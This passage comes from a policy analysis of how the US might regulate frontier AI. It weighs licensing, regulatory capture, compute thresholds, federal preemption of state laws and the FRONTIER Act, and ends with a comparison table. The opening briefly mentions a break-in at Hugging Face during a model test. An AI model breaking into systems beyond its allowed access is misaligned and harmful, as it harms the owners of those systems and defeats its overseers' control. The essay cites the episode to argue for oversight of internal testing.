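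A licence that applied only to releases would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. To cover internal deployment, the regulator would need to approve the conditions under which a company trains and tests its most capable models, before knowing exactly what those models can do.

In June 2026, without any licensing law, the government forced Anthropic to end public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models by imposing export controls, which it lifted at the end of the month. Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. A licensing statute could have set out in advance what would lead to a suspension and how Anthropic could contest it.

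### Objections to a dedicated regulator

Critics expect the largest developers to capture any new regulator, so that it serves their interests. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentator's newsletter, argues that the Accord's four layers describe what its signatories already do. If Congress turned them into law, those companies would comply at little extra cost, while smaller rivals would have to build the same systems from scratch. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, sees the companies' warnings about extinction as cover for a "cartel of billionaire AI companies", according to Wright. Ferguson, who wants new law to wait, has warned that companies could use safety rules as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

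Companies could capture a dedicated regulator, but leaving them to police themselves would give them even more control. Congress can reduce the risk of capture by setting conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff, which the 2023 Hawley–Blumenthal framework included, and by barring companies from choosing their own evaluators. Hawley now prefers liability to rules that companies help to write. The courts that decide liability cases are harder to capture than an agency that meets regularly with the same few companies.

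The cost to new competitors depends on whom the law covers. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.04% of OpenAI's $50 billion in revenue but a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. California spares smaller companies most of this cost by applying its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But a company below that threshold can also train a dangerous model, especially if it has wealthy investors.

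Computing thresholds also go out of date. Suppose that developers halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months. After four years, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴, well below both California's threshold and the EU's. A regulator could lower its threshold, but the new threshold would cover far more developers, most of them doing nothing dangerous by the standards of the day. It would do better to test models above a computing threshold and use the results to decide which ones to restrict.

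A new agency would find it at least as hard as the FTC does to hire experts. The federal government has begun to build expertise at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the center access to unreleased models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had since 2024. But a 2026 spending package allowed the center only up to $10 million (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), an amount OpenAI earns in a little over two hours.

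AI companies could fund the regulator instead. In July 2026 the White House was considering a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers and charges them for it, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Fees from developers could support salaries closer to what AI companies offer, but they would also make the regulator depend on the companies it supervises. Congress could limit that dependence by setting a compulsory fee that a company could not reduce by complaining.

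A new agency would also be subject to political pressure. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss its leaders as easily as the FTC's, and could order them to license a favoured company's model. Written licensing criteria would help, because a competitor or a state might be able to challenge a decision that ignored them. State laws also provide another means of enforcement if the federal regulator does nothing.

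For three years, the Obernolte–Trahan draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models, while leaving general consumer protection laws in place. Its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which Trahan's office said would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress would be replacing enacted state laws with duties that a federal agency might not enforce.

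Supporters of a single federal law reply that a developer trains one model for the whole country and should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. So far, the state rules conflict only mildly. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, for example, will usually meet both California's and New York's deadlines. A more serious conflict would arise if one state required a safeguard that another banned.

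President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws were "onerous", according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, replied that "an executive order can't block states".

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which made a stronger federal law more likely. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, which would cover some of the internal use that consumer law misses. But Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and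 the Democratic majorities are too small to override a veto on their own.

| Proposal | Defects it would address | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Use Section 5 as it stands | The belief that AI companies are exempt | Every legal limit on unfairness cases, unless the *Keppel* theory succeeds |
| Enforce the Accord as a promise | Lack of any stated duty for internal testing | Vague terms, no first fine, freedom to withdraw |
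| Treat a Section 5 breach as a rule violation | No first fine; the dishonesty condition for refunds | Doubt about what counts as unfair |
| Restore refunds under Section 13(b) | Victims who cannot recover money | Harm that has not happened |
| Extend the FTC Act to nonprofit developers | Charities outside the profit test | The need to prove consumer injury |
| Allow ordinary rulemaking on frontier AI | Slow procedure; proof that a practice is prevalent | The FTC's lack of technical staff |
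| Protect "persons" from unreasonable risk | Third-party harm; low-probability disasters | Disputes over how much risk is unreasonable |
| State frontier AI laws | Missing safety plans and incident reports; no first fine | Low fines; no approval before release |
| EU AI Act | Weak access to models; low fines; no power to recall | Some models used only internally |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacked businesses; the need to prove intent | Pathogens and other dangers besides hacking |
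| FRONTIER Act | Reliance on companies' own assurances | Possible loss of state enforcement |
| Licence for release | The FTC's burden of proving a risk before harm occurs | Training and internal use |
| Licence that also covers training and testing | Dangerous internal deployment | Capture, scarce expertise and political control |
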